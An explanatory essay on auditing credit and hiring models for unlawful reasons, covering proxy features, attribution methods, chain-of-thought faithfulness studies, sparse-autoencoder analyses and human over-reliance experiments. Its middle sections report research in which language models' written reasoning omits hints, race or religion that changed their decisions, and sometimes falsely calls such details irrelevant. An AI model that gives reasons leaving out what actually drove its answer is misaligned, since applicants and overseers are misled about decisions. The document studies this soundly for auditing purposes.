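An auditor looking for unlawful reasons at least knows which attributes to worry about, but a model can act on ethnicity without having it as an input. Suppose a bank trains a model to reproduce its former loan officers' scores. The officers deducted 20 points from everyone in group B and nothing from group A. Each group has 1,000 applicants with equally good records. As with the district lender, 80% of group A live in the north of the city and 80% of group B live in the south.

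The bank deletes ethnicity from the data before training but keeps the district. In the north, 20% of the applicants belong to group B, so the officers deducted 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average. In the south they deducted 0.8 × 20 = 16. The model can't distinguish the groups within a district, so its best prediction is to deduct 4 points from every northerner and 16 from every southerner. The average deductions are then:

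- Group A: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 16 = 6.4
- Group B: 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 16 = 13.6

Deleting ethnicity reduced the gap between the groups from 20 points to 7.2. Every attribution to ethnicity is correctly zero, because the model does not use it. If the bank added enough other fields, such as former school and bank branch, to identify each applicant's group exactly, the full 20-point gap would return, but the attribution to ethnicity would still be zero.

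Stand-ins can also be hard to spot individually. If a model spreads a deduction of 12 points evenly over six fields, each contributes only 2. A notice that lists four reasons might then mention none of the six fields, because debts and missed payments contribute more.

Even when ethnicity is an input, its attribution will be zero if the bank takes its reference from the applicant's own group.

Attributions become more useful when the auditor averages them by group. With a northern reference, the attribution to district is −12 for each southerner and 0 for each northerner. The average is −2.4 in group A and −9.6 in group B. The difference is 7.2, which is the whole gap between the groups, so she now knows which feature to investigate. The figures match exactly because this model adds up its features. If features interact, the way the gap is divided among them depends on the attribution method,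 as it did in the small lending model.

### Evidence of disparate treatment

An attribution best helps the auditor prove disparate treatment when the model takes ethnicity as an input. If ethnicity has a large attribution, and changing that input changes the decision, she has direct evidence that the model treats otherwise identical applicants differently.

A large attribution to the district proves less. If data from outside the model show that the district is a proxy for ethnicity and does not predict default, the bank loses its most obvious defence. But the auditor still has not shown why the bank used the district. She needs evidence about the people involved, such as the reasons staff recorded for including the field or a warning they ignored.

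The lender can prove very little by showing that a feature has a small attribution, because the small value may only reflect the choice of reference or a deduction spread over many proxies for the feature. A large attribution that an intervention confirms does establish that the model depends on the feature.

A lender that discovers a bias may retrain its model and offer new explanations as proof that the bias is gone. The experiment by El Kacemi and colleagues on the legal language model gives a reason to reject such proof. The attributions changed, but neither their own penalty nor a more conventional one based on gendered word pairs reduced the disparities. They had defined a meaningful improvement in advance as a fall of at least 0.05 in the difference between groups' rates of positive predictions.

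They also describe an earlier study by Brandl and colleagues, which used judgments from the same court. Five methods for making the model fairer did not work consistently. A measure of how well the explanations reproduced the model's predictions hardly changed, from 77.4 before any intervention to between 77.0 and 78.8 afterwards. Since neither study reliably removed bias, neither shows how removing it would affect the faithfulness of explanations.

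Wang and colleagues, whom El Kacemi and colleagues also cite, studied models that detect hate speech. They found that explanations helped to flag individual biased predictions but were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Explanations may therefore be better for finding a bias than for certifying that a model has none.

### Finding and confirming a bad reason

The cases suggest a procedure in four steps.

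1. Suspect. The auditor lists features that could predict the answer for the wrong reason. She should ask how the data came together, since the COVID-19 shortcuts arose because positive and negative images had different sources. She should also look for results that are surprisingly good, such as the older image model's score on horses, and ask people who know the field what they would find odd. For a lender, she checks which fields predict ethnicity.

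2. Explain. She runs the explanation method on many real cases and groups similar explanations, in order to find suspects that she had not thought of. To check a suspect that is already on her list, she follows the advice of Adebayo and colleagues and chooses cases that contain the feature, then explains the output that it supposedly favours. For a loan refusal, this means explaining the refusals of southerners, not the approvals of northerners.

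3. Intervene. She changes the suspected feature in the original model's inputs and leaves everything else alone. She should do this in both directions, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they removed the mark from a horse and added it to a car. She also needs a control like the random patches on the X-rays, because almost any edit can shift a score a little. If several fields may stand in for one another, she changes them together. An effect confirms that the model uses the feature, though not that the feature is a bad reason.

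4. Retest. After the developer has repaired the model, the auditor measures its accuracy on cases where the suspected feature no longer goes with the answer, such as horses without copyright marks. For a lender she also compares outcomes between groups again. Then she repeats the search, because the new model may have found another stand-in. If the bank replaced the district with the applicant's bank branch, and branches divided the groups as the districts did, the retrained model would deduct 12 more points for a southern branch and the gap would still be 7.2.

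## Explanations of language models

A bank could give the refused applicant's whole file to a language model and ask for a decision with reasons. The model would produce both in fluent English, and the bank would not have to choose a reference or an attribution method. Many researchers accept such text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that built chain of thought into a model or dataset, 244 also treated it as a way to make the model interpretable. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did so.

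### How an answer can bypass its stated reasons

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating each from the user's prompt and the text it has already written. When it writes the decision, the application form is still part of its input, so the applicant's name can affect the decision directly, even if the reasoning never mentions it.

Her name can also affect which considerations the model writes down. If it makes the model more likely to write about her debts than about her clean repayment record, the written reasoning may properly support a refusal. The debts are then a real cause of the decision, but the text does not mention that they outweighed everything else because of her name.

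Someone who says that a language model's stated reasons caused its answer is claiming that the explanation leaves out no important cause and that the steps in it affected the answer. Researchers test these two claims with different experiments.

### The hint experiment

Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning leaves out a cause of its answer by adding a cause themselves. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an online essay, they compared similar prompts that differed in one biasing feature. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) lists examples of such features, including answers that followed a positional pattern or were attributed to an authority. The features changed the models' answers, but the models rarely mentioned the features.

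The usual version now has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer changed to the hinted one.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint to test two reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning before they answer. Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

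Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters are public, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two standard sets of exam-style questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 cases, a written hint changed the answer to the one it suggested. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size had almost no relation to its rate.

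### Why the rates differ

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one study and 74.8% in the other. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed in the meantime, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements.

The rates vary greatly with the kind of hint. The table shows them for Young's five written hints, with the same cases judged in two ways. It leaves out the sixth hint, which reordered the options so that the target came first, because that hint has no text to acknowledge.

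| Hint | Cases | Keyword search, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| A data tag contains this answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

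Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, while solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. How often a model acknowledges one conspicuous hint is therefore a poor guide to how often it would mention a name or an address on a loan form.

The two right-hand columns differ because the judges applied different definitions. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three methods on the 10,276 cases. A keyword search counted 74.4% as acknowledging the hint. When a panel of three language models reviewed the cases that the search had missed, the figure rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%. (The keyword rates that Young lists by type of hint imply about 82% overall, so at least one of his keyword figures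 must be wrong.)

For the professor hint, the keyword search and panel accepted 883 cases that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet accepted only two that they rejected. A model might write that the professor favours B, work through the problem without mentioning her again, and answer B. A keyword search would find the mention of the professor, but the model has presented its working as the reason for the answer. The choice of judge can also change how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models under the search and panel, but seventh under Sonnet.

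The question Sonnet answered is closer to what a refused applicant needs to know, since a letter saying that the bank "noted" her address does not tell her that the address counted against her. But Young compared the judges only with each other, not with human-labelled cases, so the accuracy of Sonnet's 69.7% is unknown.

Some explanations may omit the hint because it had no influence, and the model switched to the hinted answer by chance. Reordering the options produced 186 such changes. If chance produced as many under the "earlier conversation" hint, those changes would make up 29% of its 650 cases, and the acknowledgement rate among the rest could be about 50% instead of 35.5%. The same number of chance changes would make little difference to the rates for hints that changed thousands of answers.

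The rate also depends on which text the researcher reads. Many models write their reasoning in a separate section before a final answer meant for the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a keyword search found the hint in the reasoning but not in the final answer in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, and the reverse in 0.5%. The search terms included common words such as "source" and "consistent", which probably inflated the count for the long reasoning sections. A final answer may also lack an acknowledgement just because it is short, since the prompt asked the model to select exactly one option. Still, a bank that passed on only the final answer could easily leave out an influence that the reasoning had mentioned.

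### Altering the reasoning

A model's written reasoning may mention every important input and still have no effect on the answer. Researchers test for this by altering the reasoning and having the model answer again. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it. According to Young's account in *Lie to Me*, they found that how much Claude models' answers depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks.

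Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models by removing one sentence of reasoning at a time. They call the percentage of removals that change the answer "necessity". They also gave the model each sentence alone, and call the percentage that reproduce the answer "sufficiency". Their score is

necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

When GPT-5.4 classified reviews as positive or negative, its necessity was 0.1% and its sufficiency 98.2%, so its score was practically zero. On 486 medical questions, removing any one sentence of its reasoning changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time. Writing out the reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on maths problems by 55 percentage points, yet removing a single sentence changed its answer in only 3.6% of cases.

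Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" when it neither improves accuracy nor contains necessary steps. The label may be wrong for reasoning that makes the same point several times. If three sentences each say that a review is negative, removing one does not change the answer, just as changing one of an applicant's three southern entries did not change the district lender's decision. One of their experiments supports this reading. When a review contained conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, necessity rose to between 28% and 35% for three models that had scored low on ordinary reviews. When several sentences make the same point, an auditor should therefore also remove them all at once.

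Very high scores need checking too. OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88.3% and a sufficiency of 1.6% on the reviews. The task has only two possible answers, so random guessing would reproduce the original answer half the time. So low a sufficiency suggests that the model often gave no usable answer to the altered text, which would raise its score without showing that it relied on each step.

A reasoning step can also influence the answer in a way the written reasoning does not show. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, map which earlier steps each step logically needs. They then measure how much the model's predictions depend on earlier steps, and define unfaithfulness as the share of that dependence that falls on steps that are not logically needed. Answers with a higher share tended to be more uncertain but were not consistently more likely to be wrong.

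Tests of this kind cannot reveal an input that the reasoning omits. A model might depend on every sentence it writes about an applicant's debts and also lower her chances because of her name, without mentioning it.

### The effect of training

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models mentioned cues significantly more often than other models. They suggest that training with rewards based on fixed rules encourages this. Basu and Chakraborty also credit reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding some outputs over others. However, they relied partly on Grok-4's behavior in their tests to classify its reasoning mode as lacking such training, so its low score is weak evidence for their view. They also cite Han and colleagues, who found that rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

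Most of these comparisons involve models that differ in many ways besides training. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) compared the loan decisions of two related models, QwQ-32B, which is a reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which learned from example answers. The researchers excluded candidate factors that a model had mentioned, and the share excluded for this reason was almost the same for both (97.0% and 97.2%). They also found the same number of influential factors that each model had not mentioned. A bank should not assume that a reasoning model will explain its loan decisions more faithfully.

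### What incomplete reasoning can show

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defends the usefulness of reasoning text in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (METR, 2025). METR treats the text more as a scratchpad than as a report. If a model can carry out a calculation only by writing down the intermediate steps, those steps should appear in the text.

To test this, METR chose maths questions that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts, then added a clue to the answer. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements to puzzles that the model had to solve first. One gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without writing out its reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how it had worked it out.

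Many of the remaining runs would fail a stricter test, because the model worked through the clue without stating that it was using one. But a second model, which saw the reasoning and not the clue, still detected 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue, across all clues, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that had not. METR wrote prompts to make the models use the clues reliably, and acknowledges that this could have made them mention the clues more often than usual.

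*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that hint experiments wrongly treat incomplete explanations as unfaithful. This is a reasonable defence of the chain of thought as a working record, but it does not help a lender, whose refusal notices must include every principal reason.

METR's results are also least reassuring about discrimination, where a refused applicant most needs reassurance. The models left out simple clues most often, because they could use them without writing anything down. A name or a religion on an application is a simple clue in this sense. The reasoning may well show that the model miscalculated the applicant's ratio of debt to income, but the absence of any mention of her ethnicity is very weak evidence that ethnicity played no part.

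### Hiring and loan decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, show how much a model's stated reasons can leave out when it makes a legally regulated decision. They asked language models to screen real information technology résumés, changing the names so that the same résumé seemed to come from a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

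In a simple version of the task, the models showed almost no bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The differences favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Treating candidates worse because they are White or male is also disparate treatment.

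The researchers then searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. Neither method found any mention of race or gender. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. Its decision changed with the demographic signal for 63 résumés. Its reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender in any of these cases, so a compliance officer reading it would have found only neutral reasons.

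Asking for reasoning sometimes changed the decisions. With Meta's company description in the prompt, three leading models showed racial differences of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The differences disappeared when the models had to reason first, then returned when the researchers told them to be highly selective. A good result from a simpler prompt may not carry over, so a firm has to test its own prompt, including any instructions about how many people to accept.

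Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unstated factors in seven models' decisions on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. A language model first read a few applications and proposed factors that might matter. For each factor, the researchers made paired versions of the applications that differed only in that factor, and counted the pairs in which one version was approved and the other refused. They reported a factor as an unstated bias if significantly more decisions changed in one direction than in the other and the reasoning cited the factor in at most 30% of the changed pairs. Comparing the two directions matters because some decisions may change by chance.

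Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. In one pair, its reasoning described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Five models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 points, and two models approved formally written applications 3.3 and 4.4 points more often.

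To check the method, the researchers gave a model secret biases through its instructions, and the method detected 34 out of 40. The program that looked for mentions agreed with human readers on 84% of a sample, and when it was wrong, it tended to report a mention where they found none. The method can find only factors that a person or a model has proposed, and the altered applications may differ in more than the intended factor. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore treat its results as candidates for an audit, not as proof of discrimination.

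The definition of an unstated bias also has a gap that matters for compliance, because a model that dismisses a factor as irrelevant counts as having mentioned it. Grok 4.1 Fast often dismissed demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such a detail nevertheless changed the decision, the model's reasoning would contain a false denial, but the method would not list the detail as an unstated bias.

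### Accounts of internal computation

Since the written reasoning can omit an influence, researchers also look for it inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list from a large dictionary of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time:

activity ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

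Each d is a feature, and each a is how strongly that feature is active, which is usually zero. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. If one is active mainly in passages about missed payments, they may call it the "missed payments" feature. Researchers who propose a circuit make a more ambitious claim, that certain internal parts and the connections between them carry out a particular calculation.

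A feature's label shows only that the feature is active when a subject comes up. Researchers test whether the model uses the feature by removing it and checking whether the answer changes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, ran this kind of test on five models with four sets of questions. They identified the features active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning, then subtracted them from the model's activity and measured how far the probability of its answer fell.

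As a control, removing the same number of other active features at random had almost no effect. A control matched for the size of the change gave the same result. The overlap between the features active in the two conditions was generally high, but it hardly predicted how much the answer depended on the shared features. In a case study, some features that affected the answer did not appear in the written reasoning. The shared features may matter partly because they are strongly active, since removing the same number of the most active features lowered the probability slightly more.

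Karvonen and Marks used an intervention of this kind to reduce bias. They compared a model's average activity for prompts with different racial or gender signals, and took the difference as a direction, u. For any new activity v, they replaced its position along this direction with the midpoint between the two groups, b:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The edit brought the differences in interview rates below 2.5 points, and typically below 1. The researchers had found the directions using synthetic prompts, but the edit also reduced bias on real résumés where the only racial signal was an affiliation with a historically Black university. The overall acceptance rate in unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8%, so the edit had not just disabled the screening. These results are much better evidence than a label would be that an internal representation related to race affected the decisions. They do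 not prove that the directions represent race alone, since the directions could include anything correlated with race in the synthetic prompts.

Explanations that label the features an autoencoder finds in a language model need the same control that exposed faulty saliency maps, which is to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. Even an untrained network turns different words into different patterns of activity, so an autoencoder could find a feature that responds to "university", and that a researcher could sensibly label, in a network that has learned nothing about universities. If the trained network's features are no easier to label than the random network's, the labels are not evidence of what the model learned. Removing features from the trained network and measuring the effect on its answers is a better test, because a random network gives no meaningful answers to begin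 with.

Several accounts can also fit the same network, even if they pass every intervention. Take the district lender's rule, which applies a higher bar when at least two of three entries are southern. Let n be the number of southern entries. A small network can calculate the rule with two internal units:

- unit 1 = n − 1, or 0 if that is negative
- unit 2 = n − 2, or 0 if that is negative
- higher bar = unit 1 − unit 2

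The output is 0 for applicants with zero or one southern entry and 1 for those with two or three. One researcher might say that the network counts southern entries, and that unit 2 measures how far the count exceeds two. Another might say that it checks combinations, and that unit 2 detects applicants whose three entries are all southern. Unit 2 equals 1 for those applicants and 0 for everyone else, so both descriptions fit. Switching unit 2 off raises the output for a fully southern applicant from 1 to 2, as both descriptions imply. Unit 1 can also be described in two ways, as how far the count exceeds one or as the number of southern pairs, minus one if all three entries are southern.

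The ambiguity is harmless if the bank only has to report the rule, since both accounts give the same one, but it matters if someone claims to have found the single correct description of how the network computes its answer. The parts of a larger network can be grouped in many more ways, so an auditor should ask which alternative accounts the researchers tried and which intervention ruled them out.

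In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognise unfaithful pieces of reasoning from how a model's internal activity changes across layers and over the course of the text. Its accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful cases, was about 75% for one model and 74% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. It did considerably better than a language model that read only the text, but a bank that relied on it to approve explanations would misjudge about one in four.

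### What a firm can tell a rejected applicant

If the bank did use a language model to refuse the applicant, it should not send her the model's reasoning as the reasons for the decision, or tell her that ethnicity played no part because the reasoning never mentions it. It can truthfully tell her that a language model assessed her application, which information the model received, and whether a person reviewed the result. It can also report the effect of changes it has tested.

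For example, her debts might appear in the reasoning as the cause of the refusal. The bank can test this by running the application again with lower debts and everything else unchanged. Because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, the bank should run both versions many times. Suppose the model approves her actual application in 4 of 100 runs and the version with £8,000 less debt in 93 of 100. The bank could then write: "Your level of debt was a reason for this decision. With £8,000 less debt, our system would very probably have approved your application."

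That sentence does not establish that debt was the only principal reason. The bank also has to test the other entries, in combination where they may act together, and rank the results by a rule it fixed beforehand. It has to vary things it would never list as a reason, too, such as her name and writing style. If changing her name turns most refusals into approvals, the bank has evidence of disparate treatment and must decide the application again by other means.

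Tests on many applicants can support a more general statement if the bank gives the numbers. If it changes the names on 300 applications and no decision changes, it can report that result for the names and the prompt it tested, but it cannot claim that a name never matters. A model that changed its decision for 1% of applications would still have about a 5% chance of showing no changes in a test of that size.

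A safer arrangement would use the language model only to extract figures from the applicant's documents, and a published scorecard to make the decision. The reasons would come from the scorecard. The model might still misread a payslip, so the letter should list the figures used in the scorecard and tell the applicant how to correct them. Young describes a similar approach by Lyu and colleagues, in which a language model translates a question into a computer program and running the program gives the answer.

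## How explanations affect the people who read them

A bank may also show its model's explanations to a loan officer who reviews each refusal before it goes out. Several laws, including the AI Act, rely on this kind of human review. An explanation might help the officer notice that a refusal is wrong, or it might make the officer more likely to approve it anyway. Researchers test this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they accept it.

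### Measuring appropriate reliance

The officer relies on the model appropriately if he follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, name the two ways to fail:

| | Officer follows the model | Officer overrules the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
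| Model wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the officer follows, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right ones that he overrules. The bank needs both rates because overall accuracy can rise even when one of them gets worse. Suppose the model is right about 80 of 100 applications, so that an officer who followed every recommendation would decide 80 correctly. Without explanations, the officer overrules 16 of the 80 right recommendations and follows 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so he decides 64 + 10 = 74 applications correctly. With explanations, he overrules only 4 right recommendations but follows 19 wrong ones, so he decides 76 + 1 = 77 correctly. His accuracy rises by three percentage points, but his over-reliance rate rises from 50% to 95%.

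Much of the early evidence in favour of explanations may come from studies in which people decided better with an AI and its explanations than alone, but the AI would have done better still without them. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight such studies. In one, people guessing others' income bracket were right 65% of the time alone and 73% with help, but the AI was right 75% of the time.

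People may also agree with wrong advice without being influenced by it. An officer who chose between approval and refusal by tossing a coin would agree with half of the model's mistakes, and a careful officer may independently make the same mistake as the model. An experiment therefore needs a comparison group that decides without advice.

### Why a rise in stated trust proves nothing

Suppose the bank adds explanations to the officers' screens, and a survey finds that their average trust in the model rises from 3 to 4 out of 5. The rise is good if they had trusted the model too little but bad if they had trusted it too much, and the survey doesn't distinguish between these cases. Much research has nonetheless aimed to increase trust. According to Afroogh and colleagues, users' trust was the central aim of the explainable AI programme that DARPA, the US defence research agency, began in 2016.

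Even an explanation without content may raise trust. In an older experiment, Langer and her colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let someone go ahead of them. When the request was small, 60% agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if they heard that the person was in a rush, and 93% if the person said "because I have to make copies". Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried something similar with a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

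When asked whether they trusted the algorithm, people gave a median answer of 3 out of 5 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones. Nobody chose the salad in the group without explanations, while four people did in each of the other groups. The groups were very small, and a split as uneven as four to none would occur about 9% of the time even if the explanations had no effect. The empty text also promised that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm", and the people who chose salad after reading it said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have responded to that promise, not to the mere form of an explanation.

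Eight of the ten people who saw empty explanations agreed that the explanations' scope and content were just right, the same number as in the group that saw real ones. So a bank whose officers say they find the explanations sufficient has not shown that those officers can oversee the model.

Implausible explanations can also make people trust a system less than its accuracy warrants. In an image-classification experiment reported in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed.

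How much people say they trust a model may not match how closely they follow it, either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found that people reported slightly more confidence in a simple, visible model than in a complex, hidden one (a difference of 0.25 on a five-point scale), but followed both equally closely. A repeat of the experiment found no clear difference even in confidence. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), people who reported more trust in an AI followed it more often on one of two measures when it was wrong, but not when it was right.

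### When the advice is wrong

In the studies that Bansal and colleagues list, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people, so people could do well by copying it. Bansal and colleagues' own experiments, with about 1,600 participants, used an AI roughly as accurate as a person. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. Some saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews was a set of highlighted words.

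On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. Together they reached 89% when participants saw only the AI's confidence, and 88% when they also saw the most influential words. Explanations produced no significant gain on any of the three tasks. When the AI was right, an explanation of its answer made people more likely to be right too. When the AI was wrong, an explanation made them less likely to be right on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, but raised their accuracy by five points on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes about books for themselves, so participants learned to discount its advice.

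The LSAT result applies most directly to explanations written by language models. One of the researchers wrote a short argument for every answer option, including the wrong ones, and participants saw the argument for whichever option the AI had chosen. A bank that asks a language model to justify a refusal may likewise get a competent argument for a wrong decision. But a person wrote these arguments, so the experiment does not measure how persuasive a current model's arguments would be.

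For legal oversight, this means that showing a reviewer explanations won't necessarily make him a better check on the model. A bank that already shows its officers the model's confidence may gain nothing by adding highlighted reasons, and the officers could miss some errors they would otherwise have corrected.

People can understand an inherently interpretable model better without making better use of it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted features. The model used either two features or eight, and only some participants saw the weights, but everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output, but they were no more inclined than the others to follow it on ordinary apartments,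 where following it would have helped them.

The researchers then showed them a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who could see the weights corrected the price less than people who could not. The reported statistics imply a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment and about a third in the second, which used prices typical of the whole US. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from how odd the apartment was. In their last experiment, half the participants read a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Those participants corrected the price more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

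The visible weights still helped the researchers, who chose the odd apartments because they could see from the weights that the model overvalued bathrooms. The researchers had time to think about the model as a whole, while the participants were dealing with one apartment after another. A bank with a scorecard should therefore have someone study it before officers use it, and should not count on an officer with forty files to notice a bad weight. An automatic flag on unusual applications would help the officer more.

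### Clinicians and a biased model

The most worrying result for oversight comes from medicine, because the readers were professionals and the explanations pointed to the model's fault. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician judged two cases without a model, then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions.

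In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps on the X-ray, and they could highlight irrelevant areas, such as signs of low bone density, which is common at that age.

| | Change in accuracy from the baseline of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
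| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss (the rounded figures differ by 2.2), with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may therefore have helped somewhat, although the abstract concludes that they did not mitigate the harm. But even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians worse off than with no model.

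To overrule the biased model, a clinician had to see that the highlighted area was bone, guess that the model was using bone density as a sign of age, and realise that the diagnosis was based on age. Similarly, a loan officer who sees from an attribution that an applicant's district lowered her score has to recognise the district as a stand-in for ethnicity.

Malcom and Smith note that the US Food and Drug Administration has called for clinicians to be able to review the logic of medical AI. A study by Jabbour and colleagues gives a reason not to treat such review as the main protection against bias. The study used written cases in a survey, so clinicians with a real patient might have taken more care or had less time. Either way, finding the bias before deployment is safer than hoping each reader will spot it.

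Explanations may add little even when a model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a saliency map as well, but the gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so the evidence on clinicians is weaker than the number of studies suggests.

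### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people over-rely on AI because they weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, not because they are incapable of doing otherwise. In many experiments, reading an explanation takes about as long as doing the task, so the explanation saves no effort. If this account is right, explanations should reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

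Researchers used mazes to test whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI, meaning how often people accept its wrong answers. Participants had to say which of four exits was the true one, and an AI with 80% accuracy suggested an answer. Some groups also saw the AI's suggested path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with the highlighted path as without it. In the largest mazes, 50 squares wide, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance. Written directions ("left, left, up") did not, because people had to trace them square by square.

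The researchers then made errors as obvious as they could, by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer. The group was small, but the result shows that readers will overrule an AI if they can see that it is wrong. In another experiment, people over-relied less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. An officer whose bonus depends on how many files he closes has an incentive to check less carefully.

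These experiments refute the claim that explanations never reduce over-reliance. However, a maze is an unusually favourable case, because the explanation proves the answer. If a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is right, however the AI found it. No list of attributions proves that an applicant will default. At best, a lender can link each reason to something the loan officer can look up. Given the reason "High utilisation: 85%, from the March card statement", the officer can open the statement and find that the figure was 35%. He can catch a wrong input this way, and perhaps an unlawful reason, but he still can't check the prediction.

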